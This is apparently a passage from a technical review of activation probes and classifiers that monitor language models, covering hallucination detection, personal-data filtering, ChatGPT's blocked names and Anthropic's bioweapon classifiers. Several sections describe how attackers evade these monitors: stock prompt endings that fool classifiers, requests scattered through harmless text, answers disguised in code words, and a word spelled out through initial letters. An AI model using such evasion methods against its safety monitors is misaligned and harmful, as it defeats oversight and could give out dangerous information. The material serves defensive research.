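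| Model | Method | AUROC | Share caught at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe | 0.85 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA probe | 0.89 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% |

The linear probes did about as well on medical questions from a benchmark they had not been trained on. LoRA probes also transferred to text written by other models, with an AUROC typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on text from their own model.

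These probes run during generation and read a layer 95% of the way up the model (layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B), so they are not early in either sense. Obeso and colleagues consider them too unreliable for production. In one test, the model stopped and said it didn't know whenever a probe's score got too high. Meaningfully reducing made-up answers this way also meant losing about half of the correct ones. Incorrect labels probably explain some of the probes' errors, since a probe can't score well against them.

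A probe for invented names also tends to miss false statements about real people. Obeso and colleagues point out that many factual errors connect real things in the wrong way. If a model writes that a real mayor went to prison for a crime somebody else committed, every name in the sentence may be genuine.

### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses probes to find personal data in messages to its AI agents so that it can remove the data before further processing. Rakuten built the system with Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how they built it.

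The probes read activations from layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that runs alongside the one that answers the customer. Llama processes each message in chunks of up to 128 tokens. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations into 32,768 features, which a classifier uses to label each token as part of a personal name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

Rakuten did not want to train on its customers' real data, so Goodfire trained the probes on artificial messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. Probes on the raw activations lost much more accuracy when moved to real messages than probes on the autoencoder's features. This surprised Goodfire because most earlier studies had not found features to be better. Possible reasons include the large difference between artificial and real messages and the amount of Japanese, which Llama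 3.1 does not officially support. On the artificial data, the features helped in Japanese and mixed-language tests but not in English-only tests.

The feature-based probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. Larger models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much.

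The gap between 96% and 51% reflects training as well as access to activations, because the probe, unlike the prompted model, had learned from labeled examples. A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller text classifier that Goodfire trained on the same task. DeBERTa matched the probe at finding the exact boundaries of each name or address, and beat it when finding at least half of the item counted as correct.

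Goodfire argues that probes are easy to extend. Once the smaller model is running, adding a probe for another kind of data takes almost no extra computation and leaves the existing probes unchanged. But running a second model on every message loses the main advantage of a probe, which is that it reuses activations the main model has already computed. A company could save some of the extra compute by stopping the second model at layer 12, if nothing else uses the later layers. Using a second model also works when the main model belongs to another company that does not share its activations.

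The Rakuten probes detect personal names regardless of whose they are, which is all Rakuten needs to remove them. A company that wanted to protect one person would still have to compare each detected name with a list, and would then run into the problems OpenAI had with ChatGPT.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in The Independent article *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that a request for the name produced the error message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. In *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, 404 Media found the same behavior with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) listed three more names, Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. He noted that only the consumer apps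 were affected and that developers using OpenAI's API could get the names.

This pattern and the timing of the error both suggest a separate filter on ChatGPT's output rather than something the model had learned. ChatGPT would start to answer the question "Who is David Mayer?", stop partway and delete what it had written, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures.

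OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and that it had fixed the problem. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names were still blocked at the time.

Several people on the list had complained about false statements by ChatGPT. In March 2023 it fabricated damaging claims about Hood, an Australian mayor, who settled with OpenAI out of court, according to Willison. Benj Edwards, who covered the story for Ars Technica, wrote in a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* that the filter dated from April 2023 and followed the dispute with Hood. Blocking a name is crude, but it stops false statements about real people, which a probe for invented names tends to miss.

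Searching an answer for six names takes almost no computation, and the filter never misses an exact match. Its errors come from treating everyone with the same name as the same person. Hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, as an article in the AI Incident Database (2024) pointed out, and a teacher with a student of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. For a detector meant to find one David Mayer, every prompt about the others is a false positive. Entrepreneur reported that, after the fix, ChatGPT answered that the name could refer to several individuals.

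The filter also misses other forms of a name. Some users guessed that the block was meant to protect David Mayer de Rothschild, a British environmentalist, who denied having asked for it. ZME Science reported that ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild" and stopped only at the exact words "David Mayer". If the filter had been meant for him, users could have avoided it by leaving out his middle name.

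### The same person by name and by description

Suppose a company wants to flag every prompt about Yoko Ono. One user asks, "Where does Yoko Ono live?" Another asks, "Where does the spouse of the performer of Imagine live?" A filter that searches prompts for her name catches only the first. A filter that searches the model's answers for her name catches the second only if the answer names her instead of just calling her "she".

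A probe could catch both if it reads a layer where the model has already worked out who the description refers to. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied when models do this. They wrote 82,020 prompts that need two steps of recall, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and tried to exclude those a model could complete by a shortcut. For example, they dropped a prompt if the model still gave the right name after they removed the song's title.

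They used a method similar to Kaplan and colleagues', copying activations into a new prompt that led the model to name what the activations represented. They looked for John Lennon at the last token of "Imagine" and for Yoko Ono at the last token of the whole prompt. The table gives the average layer at which each step first became readable, over prompts of this kind that the model completed correctly. The percentages are shares of the model's depth.

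| Model | Layers | Intermediate answer (as with Lennon) | Final answer (as with Ono) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 16.2 (51%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (19%) | 16.9 (42%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 13.5 (42%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (34%) | 30.7 (38%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (17%) | 14.1 (44%) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (14%) | 13.5 (38%) |

On these averages, a probe a third of the way through the model would often be deep enough to detect Lennon from "the performer of Imagine", which takes one step of recall, but usually too shallow to detect Ono, whose name takes a second step. A probe in the first few layers would probably miss both, although it could detect either person from the name alone.

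Even a deeper probe would miss some descriptions. The final answer was readable at some layer in 71% to 86% of the prompts that models completed correctly, but in only 33% to 65% of those they got wrong despite being able to recall both facts separately. Biran and colleagues suspected that the first step sometimes finishes too late for the layers that could do the second. When they copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, up to 66% of the failed prompts produced the right answer for at least one choice of layers. If a model doesn't identify Ono from a description, it is less likely to reveal facts about her from memory, but it could still repeat details from a document or a web search.

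These prompts may also be easier for a monitor than real questions. They all stop right before the person's name, so the model has to produce it. But the answer to the question about where Ono lives is a place, and the model might arrive at it without clearly representing her name at the last token.

In longer chains, the final answer can become readable before the intermediate ones. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reading method on questions with up to four steps. With two steps, the final answer became readable at layer 10.1 of Llama 3 8B on average, a little earlier than Biran and colleagues found and just inside the first third of the model. With four steps, it became readable at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues think that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later layers select among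 them. If so, an early-layer probe might detect hints of the right person, but probably of several wrong ones too. Readings from shallow layers are also noisy, though the four-step result held up when the researchers filtered out doubtful readings.

There is also evidence of two-step recall in a commercial model. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". When they replaced the active features for Texas with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, though it also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

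The model does not resolve some indirect references until it starts writing. In another test, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku four words whose first letters spelled "bomb" and asked it to join the letters and say how to make one. The model seems to have worked out the letters separately without combining them into the idea of a bomb before it wrote the word. Someone could spell out a person's name in the same way, and a probe that read only the prompt might have nothing to detect at any layer.

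## Detecting bioweapon requests from the prompt alone

Anthropic has tested prompt-stage probes on requests for help with biological weapons, and its researchers published two studies of the problem, in 2024 and 2025. The task is to detect harm rather than subject matter, because a monitor for Claude has to let through questions about how vaccines work or how long pneumonia takes to heal. Both studies concern detection early in time, at the prompt stage, and give little reason to read early layers.

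### Features as classifiers

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tried to improve on ordinary probes by training classifiers on features instead of raw activations. These features come from sparse autoencoders, and training such autoencoders is also called dictionary learning. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as dangerous pathogens, while a single number in a raw activation means little by itself. They took each feature's highest coefficient anywhere in the prompt and trained a linear classifier on those values.

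The experiments used the middle layers of an 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet, with synthetic training prompts written by a language model. On other synthetic prompts, features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better. On a test set labeled "human", raw activations did slightly better with Claude 3 Sonnet. On most test sets, the dictionaries did best only when their training data included extra biology text.

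The advantage of features was larger when the format changed. The feature-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), compared with 0.90 for the classifier using raw activations. When a biology student asked about the long-term complications of pneumonia, the raw-activation classifier classified the question differently in standard spelling and in text-message shorthand, while the feature-based one labeled both versions harmless.

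The researchers could also use the features to see what the classifier relied on. One feature that counted strongly toward "harmless" was active on instructions to format an answer like an academic publication. In the synthetic data, such instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts, but they don't make a request safe. The researchers wrote three short endings that activated this feature and added each one to 300 harmful prompts. Both the classifier that used features and the one that used raw activations then scored almost all of the 900 altered prompts as harmless. Both had therefore learned this misleading association from the training data.

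Ordinary testing would not have exposed the fault, because several of the synthetic test sets contained the same pattern. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, its scores fell on most of those sets but hardly changed on the "human" one. A developer with only the synthetic tests would have concluded the feature was useful.

### Whether features beat plain probes

Bricken and colleagues presented their results as preliminary, and most later studies did not find that features make probes more accurate. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared feature probes with plain probes on 113 classification tasks. When both read only the last token, feature probes did better on about 2% of the tasks. Taking each feature's maximum over the prompt, as the bioweapon study did, raised this to about 20% on a sample of 60 tasks.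 The share fell to about 9% when the plain probes could also pool tokens, using learned weights.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the 2024 comparison unfairly favored features. It took the maximum of each number over the prompt for both features and raw activations, which works poorly for raw activations because their individual numbers have no stable meaning. But the team did not have the bioweapon prompts, so that task could be one of the exceptions.

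The evidence on other languages is also mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) reports that when probes were trained on English examples of harassment and violence, the feature-based ones carried over to other languages worse than plain probes did.

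Plain probes can work well in languages they weren't trained on. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes for biological harm on English conversations alone. Their AUROC on other languages was at least 0.996, almost the same as for probes trained on every language. Probes with scores this close to the maximum could still differ at low false-positive rates.

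Google DeepMind ran the test closest to Anthropic's. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues probed Gemma 2 9B for harmful intent in prompts, including some with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A plain linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks, and feature-based probes did worse. But the researchers had first used features to clean their data. They noticed, for example, that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. Without this cleaning, the plain probe would presumably have learned that difference too.

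The Rakuten system is still a counterexample, because its feature-based probes transferred from synthetic to real messages much better than plain probes did. For whole prompts, though, features seem more useful for finding faults in the training data than for detection. They may not be necessary even for that, because Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by checking which text a plain probe scored highest.

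### The 2025 study's prompts and scoring

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues returned to raw activations, aiming to reduce the computation needed for monitoring by reusing what the main model already computes. Anthropic's first system for blocking such requests used separate text classifiers, which added 23.7% to the computation, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. The researchers looked only at prompts, partly because a prompt classifier reads the same text as the main model, and partly because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens a deployed model processes.

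The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about making bioweapons and the other half harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote them according to a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers then altered the prompts, for example by translating them, putting them into code, inserting them into known jailbreak templates or adding the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

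The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous biology questions, altered in ways similar to those used in training, though the classifiers had never seen some of the alterations. Another 2,500 prompts came from red-teamers, people who had tried to break Anthropic's earlier system, and each of these prompts had drawn a harmful answer from the model. The harmless prompts included OR-Bench, a benchmark with many harmless requests that sound harmful, few of them about bioweapons. The researchers therefore expected far more false positives than in ordinary use.

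The study compared detectors by log-space AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%:

log-space AUROC = (1 / ln 100) × ∫ (share caught) d ln(false-positive rate)

Log-space AUROC is the average share of harmful prompts caught over false-positive rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. If a detector catches 30% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 60% at 1% and 90% at 10%, and the share rises evenly between those points on that scale, its score is 0.60. Rates below 1% determine half of this average but cover only a hundredth of the range in an ordinary AUROC. Scores are also lower, with random guessing getting about 0.02 instead of 0.5. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best probe of He and colleagues averaged an ordinary AUROC of 0.98 on biology conversations and a log-space AUROC of 0.82.

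### Mean, moving-average and suffix probes

Cunningham and colleagues tested three linear probes on the largest model in a family based on Claude 3 Sonnet. The mean probe scores the average activation, h̄, as sigmoid(w·h̄ + b).

The second probe uses the same training method but scores each token separately and keeps an exponential moving average (EMA) of the scores:

s_t = sigmoid(w·h_t)

EMA_t = α × s_t + (1 − α) × EMA_(t−1), starting from EMA₀ = 0

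The prompt's score is the highest value the moving average reaches. The researchers set α to 0.5, which had worked best in early trials. The newest token then counts for half of the average, the one before it for a quarter, and so on.

Suppose b is zero, and w·h is −3 for every harmless token and +3 for every token in a dangerous passage. A harmless token then scores about 0.05, and a token in a dangerous passage about 0.95. A prompt of 2,000 tokens contains one dangerous passage of 20 tokens. The mean of w·h is (1,980 × (−3) + 20 × 3) / 2,000 = −2.94, so the mean probe scores the prompt 0.050, compared with 0.047 if every token were harmless. The moving average is about 0.05 when the passage begins, rises to 0.50, 0.73, 0.84 and 0.90 over the next four tokens, and levels off at 0.95. A single isolated token with a score of 0.95 would raise it only to 0.50.

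With α at 0.5, the last four tokens account for 94% of the average. That makes the EMA probe sensitive to short passages, but a pathogen's name can easily take up four tokens, so one harmless mention might trigger it.

The suffix probe adds a question after the prompt, asking whether the dialogue contains harmful biological information, and reads the activation of the final token:

score = sigmoid(w·h_last + b)

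To continue the text sensibly, the model has to gather the relevant information from the whole prompt at that token. The question also includes a warning that harmful content may be buried, fictional or in code words. Tillman and Mossing tried a similar method on GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence and false answers. Their method was more accurate than a probe on the last token of the original text, especially with few training examples. They also point out that putting the question at the end lets the model process the text once and then answer several questions about it, using only a few extra tokens for each.

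He and colleagues also tested averaging, using probes that read the answer as well as the prompt. Their conversations about weapons averaged roughly 3,000 tokens. On a difficult set of biology conversations, some of which broke the rules, the mean probe had a log-space AUROC of 0.26 with Gemma 2 9B, while their own probe had 0.74. Their probe averages the eight highest-scoring short windows of text, so a single alarming word has less influence. However, the mean probe was among the best when the harmless conversations were ordinary chats. The harmful and harmless conversations then probably differ in subject throughout, which an average detects well.

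### Retraining the final layer

Cunningham and colleagues also tried a method between a probe and a separate classifier. They copied the model's final layer and retrained the copy to complete the suffix with "harmful" or "not". The copy takes its input from the layer below, so it reuses almost all of the main model's computation. The original final layer still produces the model's answers.

The researchers tried retraining the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, and any improvement from retraining more layers was within the variation between training runs. These classifiers did better on the test prompts than their results on the training distribution suggested. A much smaller, fully trained classifier could fit the synthetic data equally well and then do far worse on the test. The researchers think building on a larger model helps a classifier handle unfamiliar prompts.

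They thought of retraining only the end of the model because, in early experiments, linear probes continued to perform well up to the final layer. This result does not favor early-layer probes. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about 75% of the way through GPT-4o, and Smith and colleagues found that layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nearly halfway up, was the most reliable.

### Accuracy beside separate classifiers

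For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues trained four smaller models from the same family as text classifiers on the same prompts. The table lists the detectors roughly from least to most accurate and shows how much computation each uses as a share of the main model's. The researchers withheld the model's architecture for commercial reasons, and they call the computation figures marked with an asterisk illustrative only.

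| Detector | Extra computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1%* | Below the smallest separate classifier |
| Smallest separate classifier | 0.6% | |
| Second-smallest separate classifier | 2% | |
| EMA probe | 0.1%* | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | About the same as the EMA probe |
| Third-smallest separate classifier | 9% | |
| Largest of the four separate classifiers | 25% | |
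| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | Similar to the 25% classifier or slightly better |

Of these methods, the EMA probe performs best for the computation it uses. It beats a separate classifier that, by the illustrative figures, uses about 20 times as much computation, and the true ratio is probably higher. A linear probe needs only one multiplication per number in the activation, and McKenzie and colleagues estimated that their probes on Llama 3.3 70B used about a million times fewer operations than comparable language-model monitors. The mean and EMA probes also add no delay before the answer begins, whereas the suffix probe and the retrained layer must process the extra question first.

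The separate classifiers could have been stronger. Each was trained on an amount of data proportional to its size, and a company planning to run a small classifier on all its traffic would train it for longer. Tillman and Mossing mention informally that a much smaller moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly beat their best probes on harassment and violence.

He and colleagues compared their probe with a full-size classifier fine-tuned from the same model that the probe reads. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two were about equal on biology, with log-space AUROCs of 0.82. The probe did better on chemical weapons (0.76 against 0.66) and worse on general high-stakes conversations (0.67 against 0.74). These results are better for probes than those in the 2025 study, but they come from a much smaller model and from whole conversations.

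Neither type of detector fully distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject. He and colleagues had a language model write 448 plainly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to fix a typo, using biology terms that often appear in dangerous requests. All the probes did worse on these prompts than on the usual biology tests, and the fine-tuned classifier's performance fell by a similar amount. Most probes also flagged questions about how to win a computer game in which the player spreads a disease.

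### The cost of two stages

The most accurate detector in the 2025 study was the main model itself, fully retrained as a classifier. Running it on every prompt would take as much computation as the main model uses. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried the other detectors as the first stage of a cascade with this classifier as the second. They calculated the cost as

total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

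where f is the fraction of harmless prompts that the first stage sends on. The formula ignores harmful prompts because they are so rare in normal traffic.

If the EMA probe sends 5% of harmless prompts to the second stage, the two stages together use 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% as much computation as the main model. With the retrained layer as the first stage, the total is 4.25% + 5% = 9.25%. The second stage accounts for nearly all of the added computation in the first case and a little over half in the second.

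Using either first stage cut compute to less than a tenth of what running the full-size classifier on every prompt would take, without a significant loss of accuracy. At 10% of that compute, the EMA probe can send 9.9% of harmless prompts to the full-size classifier, and the retrained layer can send 5.75%. At 5%, the shares fall to 4.9% and 0.75%. The retrained layer then has to dismiss almost all harmless prompts on its own, which explains why the less accurate EMA probe made the better first stage below 5%.

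A system at 10% uses about as much computation as the separate 9% classifier and is far more accurate. It might use even less on real traffic. The test set had many harmless prompts that sound harmful, so the same threshold would probably send fewer prompts to the second stage in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that its later production system, which also has two stages, adds only about 1% to the computation.

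At some thresholds, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the full-size classifier alone. The two stages make partly different mistakes, so a first stage that passes most prompts on can remove many that the second would have flagged wrongly and few that it would have flagged correctly. A first stage that passes on too few prompts removes many that the second would have flagged correctly. The cascade treats every removed prompt as harmless, so it can perform worse than the first stage alone.

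### Prompts written to fool other classifiers

The main limitation of the 2025 study is that no attacker had tried to evade these probes. The red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models behind Anthropic's text classifiers and did not know about the probes, which read activations from a Claude 3 model. Their prompts might even have favored the probes, because prompts written to get past text classifiers could be unusually difficult for other text classifiers, including the four in the comparison.

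Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could be relatively weaker under direct attack, in part because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. An attacker who could see whether a prompt was blocked could keep rewording it until it got through. Small changes might be enough, since three stock endings fooled both classifiers in the 2024 study on almost every harmful prompt. He and colleagues did not test attackers who target the probe either, but they suggest that such an attacker could dilute the evidence by adding harmless text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that red-teamers did attack Anthropic's later production system directly.

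## The probe that screens conversations with Claude

Anthropic's production system, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses a linear probe to screen every exchange with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suspicious exchanges go on to a text classifier. The probe reads all of Claude's layers and keeps scoring while Claude writes, so it is not early in either sense. But unlike the probes in the prompt-only studies, the system has been tested on live traffic and by people paid to break it.

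### Why one classifier reads both sides

Anthropic's first system used two text classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In later tests, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past it, and both worked because neither classifier checked the whole exchange.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text, so that no single passage looks dangerous, and has the model put them back together. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer with riddles or code words, such as the "food flavorings" that stood for dangerous reagents.

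Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. The researchers applied two attacks that combined splitting and disguise to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

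Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which first judges the prompt alone and then, as the model writes, judges the growing answer together with the prompt, one batch of tokens at a time. It can therefore connect a code word with its definition, and a scattered request often becomes recognizable once the model starts to reassemble it. The classifier needed no special training, because the researchers ran their existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on the whole exchange.

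The exchange classifier was harder to break, but it used 50% more computation than the old pair, which had used a smaller model to read the answers. The researchers then built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first passed roughly 10% of traffic to the second, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 about three times its size. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of computation, the cascade takes 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Most of this computation would be unnecessary if a probe could do the first stage's job.

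### One score from every layer

For each token, the researchers join the activations from all the model's layers into one long vector. The probe's total is

z = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_L·h_L + b

where h₁ to h_L are the token's activations at each of the L layers and w₁ to w_L are the weights for those layers. This amounts to adding up one linear probe per layer, with all the weights trained together. The probe can combine evidence about individual words from early layers with evidence about meaning from later ones. But the total is incomplete until the token has passed through the last layer, so this design cannot save computation by stopping early.

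During training, the probe averages the totals of the latest 16 tokens before applying the sigmoid. Like the moving average in the 2025 study, this keeps a single stray token from triggering an alarm. Much shorter or longer windows worked less well. In use, the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average because that requires storing only one number between tokens.

A harder problem is that each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token, and much of a harmful exchange can be harmless. Suppose exchanges A and B begin with the same harmless opening. A then turns harmful and is labeled 1, while B stays harmless and is labeled 0. Ordinary training applies each exchange's label to all of its tokens, so the best fit for the opening is a score of 0.5, which is far too high for harmless text.

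The researchers therefore gave more weight to the most suspicious parts of each exchange:

loss = Σ v_t × penalty(y, sigmoid(z̄_t)), where v_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s)

Here z̄_t is the 16-token average at token t, y is the label, and the sum in the weight v_t runs over all positions s in the exchange. The penalty is −ln(score) if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − score) if it is 0.

For example, suppose each exchange has only four readings, three in the shared opening and one after it. The last reading is +3 in A and −3 in B. The probe's opening readings could all be −3 (a score of 0.05) or all be 0 (a score of 0.50). The table shows the total loss over both exchanges.

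| Weighting | Opening scored 0.05 | Opening scored 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| All readings equal | 2.35 | 1.06 |
| Most suspicious readings weighted more | 0.12 | 0.81 |

Training favors a score of 0.50 for the opening with equal weights, and 0.05 with the new weights. In A, the low-scoring opening gets less than 1% of the weight, so scoring it as harmless adds almost no penalty. In B, an opening scored 0.50 would get 98% of the weight, so giving a harmless exchange that score would add a large penalty. This weighting suits a monitor that can stop an answer after a single flag.

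Averaging and weighting each lowered the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best. Treating the highest score so far as the prediction for the whole exchange did worse, possibly because the probe then learns from only one position in the exchange at each training step.

### The probe against text classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4. The labels were scores from a text classifier fine-tuned from the same model, though plain yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of the training data did not help.

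They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get harmful information about these weapons. None of these red-teamers had supplied exchanges for training. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the detector never flagged it. This standard somewhat favors the detectors, because a flag near the end of a long answer counts as a successful defense even if the user has already seen the harmful part.

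About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It did better than the smaller text classifier from the cascade and nearly as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. In the 2025 study of prompt probes, the EMA probe beat only the smaller text classifiers. The newer probe reads more layers and has a better training method, but the two studies' tests differ too much to show how much either change helped.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. This difference is hard to see at the common threshold, which equalizes the detectors on everyday conversations, few of which are about science. The probe may flag more of these requests because it relies more on the subject of an exchange and less on whether the exchange is harmful. When the probe is used as a first stage, these errors cause some unnecessary second checks. They would be a bigger problem for a biology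 company if the probe could block requests on its own.

### Fewer layers, more successful attacks

Cunningham and colleagues also trained probes on fewer layers, and all of these let more attacks through than the probe that used every layer. This is some of the only evidence from a leading commercial model on how layers affect a probe for dangerous subjects. It does not settle whether early layers are enough, because the researchers report how many layers each probe used but not which ones.

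A probe that uses a few early layers could perform very differently from one that uses a few late layers. The loss of accuracy with fewer layers may occur because each layer contains information that the others lack, or because many layers contain the same information with different noise, which the probe reduces by combining them. In the second case, a few early layers might do nearly as well as the same number of late ones. Testing this would require comparing probes that use the same number of layers from different depths.

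The result suggests that an early-layer probe would let through more attacks than an all-layer one. That might be acceptable if it saved a lot of computation, but here it would save very little, since Claude has to run all its layers to write an answer anyway.

### Why the two detectors work better together

The best detector in the offline tests combined the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier by averaging their totals and comparing the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is zero. An attack that gets +4 from the probe and −1 from the classifier averages +1.5, so the combination catches it. A harmless virology question that gets +2 from the probe and −5 from the classifier averages −1.5 and passes.

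Averaging helps only if the detectors make different mistakes. If both have random errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between the errors, averaging multiplies that size by √((1 + r) / 2). The errors shrink by less than 3% when r is 0.9 and by 13% when r is 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attack exchanges by each detector's score and compared the rankings. The two text classifiers' rankings correlated more strongly with each other than the probe's did with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's. Adding the probe helped more than would be expected if its lower correlation came only from noise. Combining the two text classifiers gave only a modest improvement and used more computation.

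All three detectors were trained on the same exchanges, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The text classifiers process the words with their own, smaller models. The probe uses the activations of the model under attack, which may reflect how that model interpreted a disguised request. The researchers chose the weights for each pair of detectors using the test exchanges, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, but equal weights were close to the best for the pair made up of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier.

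They then tested a cascade in which the text classifier ran only if the probe's score was above a threshold. The cascade let fewer attacks through than the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation. This result depends on the second stage using both scores. If it had used only the text classifier's score, the probe could have saved computation but could not have corrected any of the text classifier's misses.

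### Costs and refusals on live traffic

The production version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses that model's activations. The second stage is again a classifier based on Haiku 4.5, and the final total is

z = 0.55 × (probe's total) + 0.45 × (text classifier's total)

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check. The full system marked 0.05% of traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

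The text classifier ran on 5.5% of traffic, so the system used about 5.5% of the compute needed to run that classifier on everything. The cascade of two text classifiers used 43%, or about eight times as much, which matches the saving that the researchers report. The added computation is 3.5% of what the last-generation system needed.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that gets answers to at least six of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

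| Design | Computation (last generation = 100) | Traffic refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers (last generation) | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

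An earlier abstract by Cunningham and colleagues, on the ICLR website, reports a refusal rate of 0.036% and a 5.4-fold reduction in computation. Those figures are for the cascade of two text classifiers, not the system with the probe.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% reported for the original system. The last-generation system in the table, a newer implementation of the same two-classifier design, refused only 0.073%. The cascade refused slightly less without the probe than with it, so the probe's clear advantage is in computation. The periods and the guarded models also differed, so small differences in refusals may mean little.

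### What the red-teamers found

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system for bounties of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No jailbreak produced sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

The production system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or about 0.5 per 100,000. This is the lowest rate of the four, compared with 0.9 for the cascade of two text classifiers and 1.9 for the last generation. But the counts are small. If the production system were as easy to break as the earlier cascade, 198,000 attempts would find one vulnerability or none about half the time. Even at the last generation's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

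The campaigns also differed because, before testing the cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria. It also tested the designs on different Claude models, whose own training to refuse dangerous requests affects the results. The evidence supports the conclusion that the probe let the system use far less compute without making it noticeably easier to break, but it is weaker evidence that the probe made the system more secure.

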